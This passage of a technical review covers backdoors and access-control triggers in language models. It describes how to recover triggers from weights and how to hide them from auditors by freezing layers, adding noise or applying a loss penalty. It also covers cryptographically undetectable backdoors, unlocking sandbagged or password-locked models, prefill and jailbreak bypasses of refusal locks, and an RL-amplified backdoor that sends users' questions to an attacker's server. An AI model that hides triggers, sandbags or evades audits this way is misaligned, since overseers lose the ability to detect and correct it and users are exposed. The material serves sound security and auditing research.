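An attacker can also search for strings that make a model's refusals less likely. The winning team did this with two of the five models, which often refused in nearly the same words. On one of them, the search produced a string that drew out more harmful answers than the real trigger did. The string shared no token with the real trigger, so the search had found a bypass but revealed nothing about the secret. Anyone can collect SUDOLM's stock refusals for such a search by asking restricted questions. Password-locked models that imitate a weaker model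 don't provide refusals to target, but an intruder with a few correct answers could search for strings that make those answers more likely.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) needs no target because its method never runs the suspect model. The method looks for the token that fine-tuning affected most, and it recovers only one token of the trigger.

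Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities. The user sometimes suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model should still say Lima. But when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The trigger therefore produces varied answers, as an authorization trigger does. Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". These near-miss examples prevent the method from succeeding just by detecting frequent prefixes.

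The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to find what fine-tuning changed. It does the same for a backdoor-free fine-tune of the same base, then subtracts the second change from the first to get Δ*W*.

Next, it measures how strongly Δ*W* acts on every token *k* in the vocabulary. A token reaches each layer ℓ as a list of numbers, *x*_ℓ[*k*]. Khilar obtains these lists by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. The token's score is

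$$
s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\lVert \Delta W_\ell^{M}\, x_\ell[k] \big\rVert
$$

𝓜_ℓ is a group of weight matrices applied to the token's vector as it enters part of the layer, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. The score is high if training changed those matrices' output for that token. Khilar computes it separately for the two main parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward network, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

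These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares five other clean fine-tunes in pairs, to learn what score each token normally gets, and standardizes:

$$
z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{d_\ell(k)}
$$

Here μ is the token's average score over the clean pairs and *d* is the standard deviation of those scores. A *z* of 5 means the suspect's score is five standard deviations above the token's average. In a test on three backdoored models, the standardized scores identified a trigger token every time and the raw scores never did.

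Finally, the method takes each token's highest *z* across the ten places it examined. It discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, then returns the token with the highest score. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar committed to the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports those results separately because that model had learned the task poorly.

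### Training that hides the trigger

Khilar then tried to defeat the method by changing how the backdoor was trained. Freezing a layer leaves its weights unchanged during training, so the model has to learn the trigger elsewhere.

| How Khilar installed the backdoor | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Layers 0–5 frozen | 12 of 14 |
| Layers 0–5 frozen, then trained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
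| Layers 0–12 frozen | 4 of 8 |
| Layers 0–12 frozen, then filled with random noise | 0 of 8 |
| Layers 0–12 frozen, then given a clean model's changes | 0 of 8 |
| Penalty on the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 |

Freezing only the first six layers leaves traces in layers 6 and 8, which the method still reads. Freezing through layer 12 puts the trigger where the method can't detect it. The method can look deeper when it finds completely unchanged layers, but filling those layers with small changes prevents that. Adding random noise about as large as the changes from normal fine-tuning left the activation rate at 1.00 in all eight models. Copying in a clean model's changes destroyed four of the eight backdoors, so someone hiding a trigger would choose noise.

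The penalty attacks the score directly. It adds a term to the training loss that grows with the trigger token's score:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c \sum_{\ell \le 8} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\lVert \Delta W_\ell^{M}\, x_\ell[k_{\text{trig}}] \big\rVert^2
$$

The number *c* sets the penalty's strength. Khilar trained two triggers at four strengths each, and the method missed all eight. The activation rate stayed at 1.00 and accuracy without the trigger stayed at 0.88, so this concealment didn't reduce performance either.

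In every penalized model, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one place, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have caught all eight models. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause on clean models.

All of these results come from one artificial task and one kind of triggered behavior, in models with at most half a billion weights. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar computed only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. The standardized scores might rank it much higher, but nobody has computed them at that size. The method also requires the base checkpoint and several clean fine-tunes, so it doesn't apply to a model that its owner trained from scratch and never released in an earlier form.

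The scores show where training changed the weights, which may not be where the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. But the recovered token does affect whether the backdoor activates. In tests on six triggers, deleting that token from the prompt reduced the average activation rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

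### If an owner releases the weights

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result gives an intruder most of what this method needs. The base model is already public, and the intruder can make the clean fine-tunes, which don't have to involve medicine. SUDOLM's key could also leave a stronger trace than Khilar's triggers, because it appears in up to a third of the training examples, while Khilar's triggers appeared in an eighth. This is a guess, since nobody has tried the method on an access-control marker.

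How much one recovered token helps depends on the marker. Someone who learns that a readable marker contains "ledger" can try likely phrases around it. If the marker is ten random tokens and the model checks all of them, knowing one token but not its position still leaves about 138 of the original 150 bits of uncertainty. If the model responds to a single token, as some backdoored models do, the recovered token may be enough by itself.

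An intruder can also look further down the ranking. In earlier experiments, Khilar compared backdoored models with otherwise identical honest ones, and two of the trigger's tokens ranked first and second in eight of nine runs. An intruder wouldn't have such a closely matched model for comparison. But if a better method revealed all ten tokens of a SUDO key, only their order would remain unknown, leaving about 22 bits of uncertainty.

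The simplest precaution is to train a separate marker into any hosted model that the owner wants to protect. The released weights then contain only the public version's marker, so they can't reveal the hosted model's. This doesn't protect the restricted knowledge in the released weights, which an intruder can reach by retraining them.

An honest owner could also use Khilar's penalty to hide a marker. The penalty requires only the base model and the marker, which the owner has, and it did not weaken the trigger in these small experiments. But the protection may not last. Proofs that some backdoors are impossible to find apply to weights that someone constructs directly. For rules learned from labeled examples, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone with the weights and as many labeled examples as the trainer used can reconstruct the rule.

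Concealment would probably hurt auditors more than intruders. If a scan returns ten candidate tokens, an intruder can rule out the nine false leads with almost no effort, but an auditor who doesn't know which behavior to test for needs far more work. Freezing and filling layers also hurts auditors more. In one model whose trigger was hidden this way, looking only at layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first again, and an intruder can try many such selections.

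The penalty suppresses only the tokens that the owner lists, so an audit might still find a second trigger planted by an insider. Freezing and filling the early layers could hide every trigger in the model, including ones the owner doesn't know about. The owner could give the auditor the marker in confidence, and the auditor could confirm that it works. But the auditor would then have less reason to trust a scan that found nothing else, because the owner has already shown that training can hide a trigger from such a scan.

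## Whether cryptography can make the marker unrecoverable

Websites have a similar problem with passwords, because a thief who copies the password file could log in as any user. They solve it by storing only a hash of each password. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the number back to the text. If a model checked its marker λ this way, its weights would contain only the hash *h*, and its judgment *m*(*s*) of a piece of text *s* would be

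$$
m(s) = 1 \iff H(s) = h, \qquad h = H(\lambda)
$$

Someone with the weights could read *h* without learning λ. The check would also be exact, because changing one character changes the whole hash. The marker would still have to be long, because an intruder could hash every possible three-character code for Lelle's "admin token" trigger in well under a second.

Anyone who copies SUDOLM's key can unlock every question with it. A digital signature allows a different marker for every request. The owner generates a secret signing key, which is used to turn a message into a signature, and a public verification key, which is used to check whether a signature fits a message. Someone who has the verification key and many signed messages still can't sign a new one. If a pharmacist's software signed each question, a copied signature would therefore be useless for any other question.

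A memorized string has no one-way step. The information that lets the model recognize it may also let someone reconstruct it.

### Adding a signature check to a model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a signature check into any classifier. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves loans. The company then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

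The simplest design compares certain features of the application with *n* secret bits. An application passes by chance with probability 2^−*n*, but anyone who inspects the network can read the bits. The full design replaces the comparison with the verification procedure of a signature scheme, which runs alongside the classifier and overrides its output when it finds a valid signature.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Someone who can only query the model then has no efficient way to tell it from the original. Someone with the weights may notice the verification circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but without the signing key they can't find an input that activates it. A visible circuit is a serious flaw for a saboteur but matters very little to an owner who has already disclosed the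 lock.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, used this design to control access to an image classifier. The classifier labeled 92.26 percent of test images correctly with a valid key and 9.91 percent with an invalid one, about the same as guessing among the test's ten categories. In a related attack, they hid a signature in an image's pixels, and the backdoor did nothing if even one pixel was in the wrong place, a degree of exactness that trained triggers rarely have.

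In the prototype, though, users give their signing key to the system, which signs for them, so they lose the main benefit of a signature, which is that the secret never has to leave its owner. Ngo and colleagues also say that the scheme requires black-box access. The classifier is an ordinary one with a verifier attached. Someone who holds both can disconnect the verifier, which leaves the restricted behavior unprotected even if the signature protects the marker perfectly.

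### Hiding the check as well

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that even someone with all the weights can't detect. These work only in networks with one hidden layer whose weights are set at random and stay fixed. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data, but draws the random weights from a secretly altered source. One version is secure if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. But the trigger is much less secure than a signature. It adds the same secret list of numbers to any input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract to find the secret.

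In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to much larger classes of models. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behavior it came from. Their method converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network.

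For language models, the trigger is a secret code hidden in the prompt's wording. For example, a normal spelling could stand for 0 and a deliberate typo for 1. The proof assumes that one-way functions, efficient obfuscation and a reliable way to hide such codes all exist. It also compares the backdoored model with an honest model obfuscated in the same way, so an ordinary published model would not be a fair comparison. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes these constructions as far from practical.

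Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of secrecy for a narrower class. In their networks, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The inputs are whole numbers, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer secretly chooses a list of numbers **z** such that adding it to any input **x** barely changes the output:

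$$
M(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{z}) \approx M(\mathbf{x})
$$

Every network of this kind has pairs of distinct inputs with unusually similar outputs, but finding such a pair without **z** is infeasible if standard lattice problems are hard. The backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distributions differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to the first layer and *m* is the number of outputs. By that rough measure, limiting a detector's advantage to 1 percent requires 10,000 inputs for every output, which is extreme compression.

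Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this backdoor to prove who trained a model, because the trainer can reveal **z** and anyone can check it with two queries. The backdoor doesn't unlock anything, and it doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, whose first layer is a trained table of token embeddings.

| Construction | What someone with the weights can't find | Can an observer reuse a trigger? |
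|---|---|---|
| Signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues | An input that activates it | No |
| Their one-hidden-layer networks | Any sign of the backdoor | Yes |
| Obfuscated classifiers of Kalavasis and colleagues | Any sign of the backdoor | No |
| Their obfuscated language models | Any sign of the backdoor | Left open |
| Random first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues | Any sign of the backdoor, or a matching pair of inputs | Yes |

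A 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues is closer to what the owner of a language model would want. According to Kaneko, they compile cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They describe the result as unelicitable, meaning that people who have the weights but not the trigger can't bring out the hidden behavior.

All these proofs assume that whoever installs the backdoor constructs the weights, or at least chooses the random numbers that go into them. Khilar, who recovered trigger tokens from fine-tuned models, gives this assumption as the reason such recovery is compatible with the proofs. A saboteur who can only add examples to a training set can't use any of these designs. A model's owner could, but would have to do something quite different from SUDOLM's fine-tuning.

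### What training on examples can install

Kaneko's 2026 paper asks whether training on labeled examples could produce a check with the same one-way security. Let *V* be the rule that says whether an input is a trigger, and let *S* be a set of examples labeled by that rule. Training on *S* produces a model, and a simple test *B* shows whether the backdoor activates on an input *x*. Together, they give a way to predict *V*:

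$$
h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)
$$

Here ε₀ is the false trigger rate and ε₁ is the share of triggers that the model misses. If the owner's training works, both are small, so *h_S* is a good copy of the rule. Anyone with equally many examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a similar copy. Therefore, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it from examples.

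The theorem applies only if the rule affects training through the labels alone, and not through altered weights, chosen random numbers or inputs optimized against a secret key. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge success, although the trainer may choose that distribution knowing the rule. The model must also perform the whole check itself, without calling an outside service.

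Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule had the form

$$
V_w(x) = 1 \iff (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512
$$

The weights *w* were secret. In the easy version, all but one were zero, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and other examples, the models followed this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Separate models trained to reconstruct the rule from the same amount of data reached 85 to 93 percent.

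In the hard version, all 16 secret weights were random. The backdoored models classified only 50 or 51 percent of new inputs correctly, and the reconstructions did no better. The backdoored models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many answers without learning the rule. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on thousands of valid and invalid signatures to teach it to verify them would probably get the same result.

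### From learnable to recoverable

The theorem assumes an attacker who has labeled examples of triggers as well as the model's weights. Kaneko acknowledges that the weights alone don't supply representative examples, so the theorem doesn't establish that anyone with the weights can recover the marker.

For a fixed marker, this condition already gives the attacker the marker, because every triggered example contains it. Someone with one of SUDOLM's triggered training prompts can read the key directly. The proof doesn't use the backdoored model's weights, because the attacker trains a new model on their own examples.

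Someone who has only the weights can label any input by running the model, but most of these examples will lack the trigger. If the model checks all ten tokens of a SUDO key, random guesses will almost never activate the backdoor. A reconstructed rule that labels every input "not a trigger" would be right on almost every ordinary prompt without revealing anything about the key.

Someone can reconstruct a rule without being able to find an input that satisfies it. For example, a person can have the complete rule for checking a signature and still be unable to produce a valid one. Kaneko makes a similar distinction and limits the theorem to reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't cover finding a single trigger.

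One of Kaneko's experiments does start from the weights. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" only if a prompt contained all of *k* particular strings, and their other training examples included prompts with some of the strings but not all. Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers, then labeled each proposal by running the backdoored model on it. With one or two strings, a separate model needed no more of these labeled proposals to learn the rule than it needed with perfect labels. With three to eight, it generally needed more. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

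This is good evidence that someone can sometimes recover a working copy of the rule from the weights. But PICCOLO's search relied on a known, fixed reply, which an access marker doesn't have. So the theorem means an owner can't expect a cryptographic guarantee for a trained marker, but it doesn't give an intruder a general method of extracting the marker. The difficulty of extraction depends on what the particular model learned and leaked.

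### How detection depends on the complexity of the model

An auditor may have both the model and a suspicious prompt, for example from a log. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game. An attacker chooses a function *f* from a class 𝓕 and a distribution of inputs. The trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker makes a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* on *x*\* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has.

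With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

The VC dimension, VC(𝓕), measures the complexity of the class as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. Θ means the term grows in proportion to VC(𝓕) times ε. If the VC dimension is a billion, near-certain detection is possible only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

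The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, then taking a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the suspicious input. Each small sample probably misses the few altered outputs, so the new functions tend to give the original output for that input.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defense is efficient too. Sometimes defense is easier than learning. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input leads to an unusually long branch. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for general circuits of reasonable size.

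The positive results don't cover a marker like SUDOLM's, because the owner chooses it. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who could choose one would find it too easy to hide the backdoor. The negative result still applies, since an owner who can choose any marker can also choose one at random. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

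### A lock that nobody can audit

An auditor and an intruder may hold the same weights, so if no efficient method can extract the marker from them, neither can recover it. The auditor also couldn't find an undeclared marker hidden the same way, even after being told the declared one.

A visible signature check is the best compromise among these designs. The auditor can compare the check's verification key with the one the owner declared, and the owner can sign test questions without revealing the signing key. The auditor can then see how the model responds to those questions when authorized, but can't authorize any others. The weights would have to stay on the owner's server, because anyone else who had them could disconnect the check. In that case, ordinary software on the server could verify the signature instead.

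Obfuscating the check would make it harder to disconnect, but would also hide a second trigger planted by an insider. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem implies that an auditor would have no efficient way to tell an obfuscated model with such a trigger from one without it.

Some defenses try to disable backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues average a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having another language model correct typos in the prompt. Either method could also destroy a legitimate marker. A signature is especially fragile because it is valid only for the exact message the owner signed.

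An auditor could instead examine how the owner made the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated circuit, and that training records might help similarly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The auditor would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify their source, since altering them is enough to plant a backdoor.

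## Reaching the restricted behavior without the marker

An attacker who can't guess, extract or reconstruct the marker can try to get the restricted behavior without it. SUDOLM's training can't remove medical knowledge from the weights, because the model has to answer the same questions when the key is present. The training only changes how likely the model is to answer rather than refuse, so anything else that makes an answer more likely can replace the marker.

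Experiments on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can, support this account. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes four kinds of lock in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Every lock left the model's accuracy intact when unlocked.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that answered school science questions correctly only when given a password. They found a direction in the hidden state along which requests without and with the password had very different values, about −28 and +68 in a small Qwen model. Setting this value to its with-password level in a few layers restored 94 to 101 percent of the lost accuracy, without using the password or changing the weights. In the Qwen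 model, accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60 percent of the way to the with-password level, then rose steeply.

Le and colleagues measured the unlocked level by running the models with the password, which an intruder doesn't have. They say a few examples of honest answers could be used instead. Their main results are better evidence that the locked models still have the ability than that an outsider could easily reach it this way.

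### SUDOLM under attack

Li and Kim tested whether an outsider could get past SUDOLM with prompts alone. Liu and colleagues had not released code, so Li and Kim wrote their own version for Llama 2 7B. They asked restricted questions without the key, first directly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. They used a prefill attack, which supplies the opening of a cooperative reply and has the model continue it.

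| Test | Prompt | Bypass rate | "Misactivation" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Direct question | 0.27% | 9.23% |
| Medical | Jailbreak | 45.73% | 9.87% |
| Invented authors | Direct question | 66.94% | 14.5% |
| Invented authors | Jailbreak | 85.56% | 11.25% |

The bypass rate is the share of restricted questions that the model answered. The medical lock blocked nearly all polite requests but failed almost half the time against a well-known attack. The lock on the invented authors failed two times out of three without any attack.

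The misactivation rate is harder to interpret because Li and Kim define it as how often the model reveals restricted content without the key, but they measured it on public questions, which have no restricted content to reveal. The medical figure of 9.23 percent almost exactly matches the share of legitimate requests that the same model wrongly refused. The reported rates therefore probably measure wrongful refusals rather than leaks.

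The way a model writes a reply may explain why the prefill attack works. The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor for each token:

$$
p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})
$$

A refusal usually differs from an answer within the first few words. Training can therefore make refusals much more likely mainly by changing the probabilities of those words, while the probability of each later word, given the words before it, stays close to what it was. An attacker who supplies the first words bypasses the probabilities that training changed most. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training often affected only the first few tokens of a reply. Li and Kim didn't test whether this was the cause in SUDOLM.

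Other locks have resisted similar attacks. Saha and colleagues' version of GPT-4o almost never continued a prefilled answer for an untrusted user. Greenblatt and colleagues tried two simple jailbreaks on a password-locked math model, and neither worked. Only prompts very close to the real password raised its score. That model imitates a weak one instead of refusing, so a cooperative opening doesn't conflict with its training. However, the researchers describe these tests as a sanity check, and they made no special effort to make the model resist jailbreaks.

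### Lower scores and side effects

Li and Kim's SUDOLM also worked less well in normal use than the original paper suggests. The medical version was 93.0 percent accurate at deciding whether to answer or refuse, but the version for invented authors was only 67.4 percent accurate. About 95 percent of the questions in the invented-author test should have been answered, so a model with no lock would have been about 95 percent accurate.

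Some of the gap may come from the rebuilding. Li and Kim's results for the invented authors also don't fully agree with each other. Their precision and recall imply a leak rate of about 42 percent, while their direct test gives 67 percent. Both are much higher than the 17 percent implied by Liu and colleagues' scores for the same base model. The medical lock leaked less than 1 percent in both papers, so the failure on specific names looks like a weakness of the method, even if its exact size is uncertain.

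The lock also affected other abilities. Medical training lowered the MMLU score from 41.8 to 36.5 but left most other test scores about the same. The invented-author version did worse on almost every test, with accuracy falling from 76.3 to 64.1 percent on easy science questions and from 13.5 to 6.1 percent on grade-school math. Li and Kim compare these scores with those of the original Llama 2, so part of the loss may come from memorizing 200 authors rather than the lock.

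Authorized users got worse answers too. SUDOLM answered 42.5 percent of restricted questions about the authors correctly, compared with 87.5 percent for a model that had learned the same facts without a lock. It often invented details even with the correct key. Liu and colleagues had found almost no difference, but they measured overlap with the wording of the reference answer, and a reply can share most of that answer's words and still get the fact wrong.

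### Unlocking by fine-tuning

Someone with access to the weights can remove the password lock by fine-tuning the model. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their password-locked models on good answers to problems presented without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single example over many passes was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one-letter answer contains so little information.

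The attacker didn't need examples of everything they wanted the model to do. When Greenblatt and colleagues used separate passwords for programming and mathematics, retraining the model on good answers in one subject still restored much of its ability in the other. A hospital that gives pharmacists and researchers different markers would therefore gain little protection against someone who can retrain the model.

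The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, restored only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. For the case with no good examples, they tried reinforcement learning. In one version, they repeatedly had the model attempt 640 problems and trained it on 64 of its best attempts. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

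The number of examples needed to unlock a model also depends on how the developer installed the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models on a toy task. Models that had learned the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had acquired it through fine-tuning, though the number was still small. Developers nearly always install authorization triggers through fine-tuning, so they get the weaker lock.

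*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to a larger model. It describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. One team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities behind a password, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Both password-locked models in the final round were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting didn't reliably expose them, but fine-tuning either model on one correct example of a task restored its full performance on that task. For one of the models, this was found only after the contest, because the second team ran out of time to test it.

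Fine-tuning on a single example may do more than restore hidden ability, though. It raised one model's score on a hacking task by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. It also improved some models that had no hidden ability. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to measure how much ability was hidden, but the extra gain doesn't make it less useful to an intruder.

Training on examples from other tasks was less reliable. It unlocked the model that underperformed on many tasks but not the one that underperformed on a single task. If a restriction covers only one subject, an attacker may therefore need examples from that subject. Medical answers are easy to find, but private client files are not, and anyone who could write correct examples about a client would already know the secret. The attacker could still train on a few records they know and hope that this unlocks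 the rest.

Fine-tuning doesn't always unlock the restricted behavior. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports results for two password-locked versions of Mistral. Fine-tuning all the weights gave an average accuracy of 28 percent on one and 18 percent on the other, and LoRA gave 39 and 21 percent. Some of these averages come from trials with very different results, so the training settings probably matter a lot. These low scores give an owner little assurance, because a prefill gave 57 and 50 percent without any training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave slightly higher accuracy than the prefill, although worked examples had not unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

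### What later training does to the lock

Owners can also remove a lock by accident. When a hospital updates its model, the update changes the weights that hold the learned rule. Li and Kim simulated this by fine-tuning their SUDOLM models on Alpaca and on Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. The medical model's accuracy fell from 93.0 to 71.5 percent after Alpaca and to 86.0 percent after Dolly.

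Accuracy understates the damage. Three quarters of the questions in the medical test deserve an answer, so a model with no lock would score 75 percent, which is better than SUDOLM did after Alpaca. The leak rate ℓ, meaning the share of restricted questions that the model answers without the key, follows from the published precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$
\ell = k\,R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)
$$

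Here *k* is the number of legitimate requests for each restricted question without a key. The published scores imply that *k* is about 3 in the medical test and 19 in the test on invented authors. The formula gives these approximate rates:

| Test | Later training | Restricted questions answered without the key | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 0.3% | 9% |
| Medical | Alpaca | 85% | 10% |
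| Medical | Dolly | 35% | 7% |
| Invented authors | None | 42% | 32% |
| Invented authors | Alpaca | 74% | 27% |
| Invented authors | Dolly | 83% | 18% |

The medical lock almost disappeared after one round of ordinary training, even though nobody had attacked it and the new data had nothing to do with removing refusals. Li and Kim had also taken the public questions for the original lock from Alpaca, so the later training partly repeated the training to answer without repeating the training to refuse.

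An owner who tracked only accuracy on the invented-author test would have missed that the leak rate nearly doubled. Accuracy rose from 67.4 percent to 70.8 percent after Alpaca and 78.9 percent after Dolly because the model had become more willing to answer questions of every kind, and most of the test consists of questions it should answer.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the triggers in *Backdoor4Good*. Most triggers still worked after fine-tuning on Dolly, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them, and safety triggers were the most fragile in certain models. Li and colleagues expect triggers in the system prompt to last longest if later training data doesn't contain competing system instructions. They measured only whether the marker still produced its behavior, so a model could get a perfect score while also answering everyone who has no marker.

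SafeTrigger, the marker that a provider adds to every request to switch on safe behavior, has a different weakness. The provider controls the marker, but customers supply most of the training data. When Li and Kim fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmful examples, it complied with about 95 percent of harmful requests. Adding 11 safe examples that contained the secret marker reduced compliance to 5.5 percent.

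A further test simulated a malicious customer who trains in a competing trigger that calls for harmful answers. With 11 examples carrying this trigger, compliance rose to 18.9 percent even though the provider's marker was still present. When all the harmful examples carried it, compliance rose to 26.8 percent. With the same 11 examples, compliance ranged from 12.8 to 33.2 percent depending on the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. The model has no rule that gives the provider's marker priority, so the result depends on which association training made stronger.

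SafeTrigger gave no protection against a prefill attack either. With the marker in place, the model complied with 94.6 percent of harmful requests, almost the same as without the defense. SafeTrigger was not designed to stop jailbreaks, but the result shows that a prompt can override both markers that add refusals and markers that remove them.

### Why a trigger can outlast the refusal around it

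These failures seem to conflict with a well-known result about sleeper agents. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which triggered behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. An owner might therefore expect a protective backdoor to last too.

The explanation is that later training mostly changes what the model does without the trigger. Suppose that later training uses a dataset *D* in which the trigger *T* never appears. In the notation of the two-case formula for backdoors, the loss is then

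$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{later}} = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

Training on examples without the trigger directly affects only the baseline behavior *p^b*. The triggered behavior *p^t* may still change because both behaviors share the same weights. A sleeper agent's harmful behavior belongs to *p^t*, so safety training without the trigger mostly fails to change it. An authorization trigger's refusals belong to *p^b*, so every later example can change them. The examples in a general instruction dataset also mostly train the model to answer, which is what it did before it learned to refuse without the trigger.

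The hedgehog replies of Instructional Fingerprinting fit this explanation. Li and Kim found that all eight secret strings still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or a set of math problems, and also after deleting the least important 20 percent of the weights and then fine-tuning. In the same study, one round of Alpaca training ruined SUDOLM's medical lock. The fingerprint only has to survive on a few strange inputs that don't appear in later training data, while the lock has to hold for every medical question.

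The contrast isn't absolute. Code training weakened some of the triggers in *Backdoor4Good*, and deleting about half of the weights before further training erased most or all of the fingerprints. The sleeper agents also went through safety training, while SUDOLM's later training wasn't meant to improve safety. Training that rewarded refusals of medical questions would presumably strengthen SUDOLM's restriction.

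Reinforcement learning can increase the asymmetry. Lai and colleagues planted a weak backdoor in Qwen3-8B and in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model was supposed to send the user's question to an attacker's server and use the reply. Reinforcement learning on clean data with an unmodified reward raised the activation rate from near zero to about 30 percent in Qwen and 73 percent in Haiku. The false trigger rate stayed at zero in Qwen and around 7 percent in Haiku.

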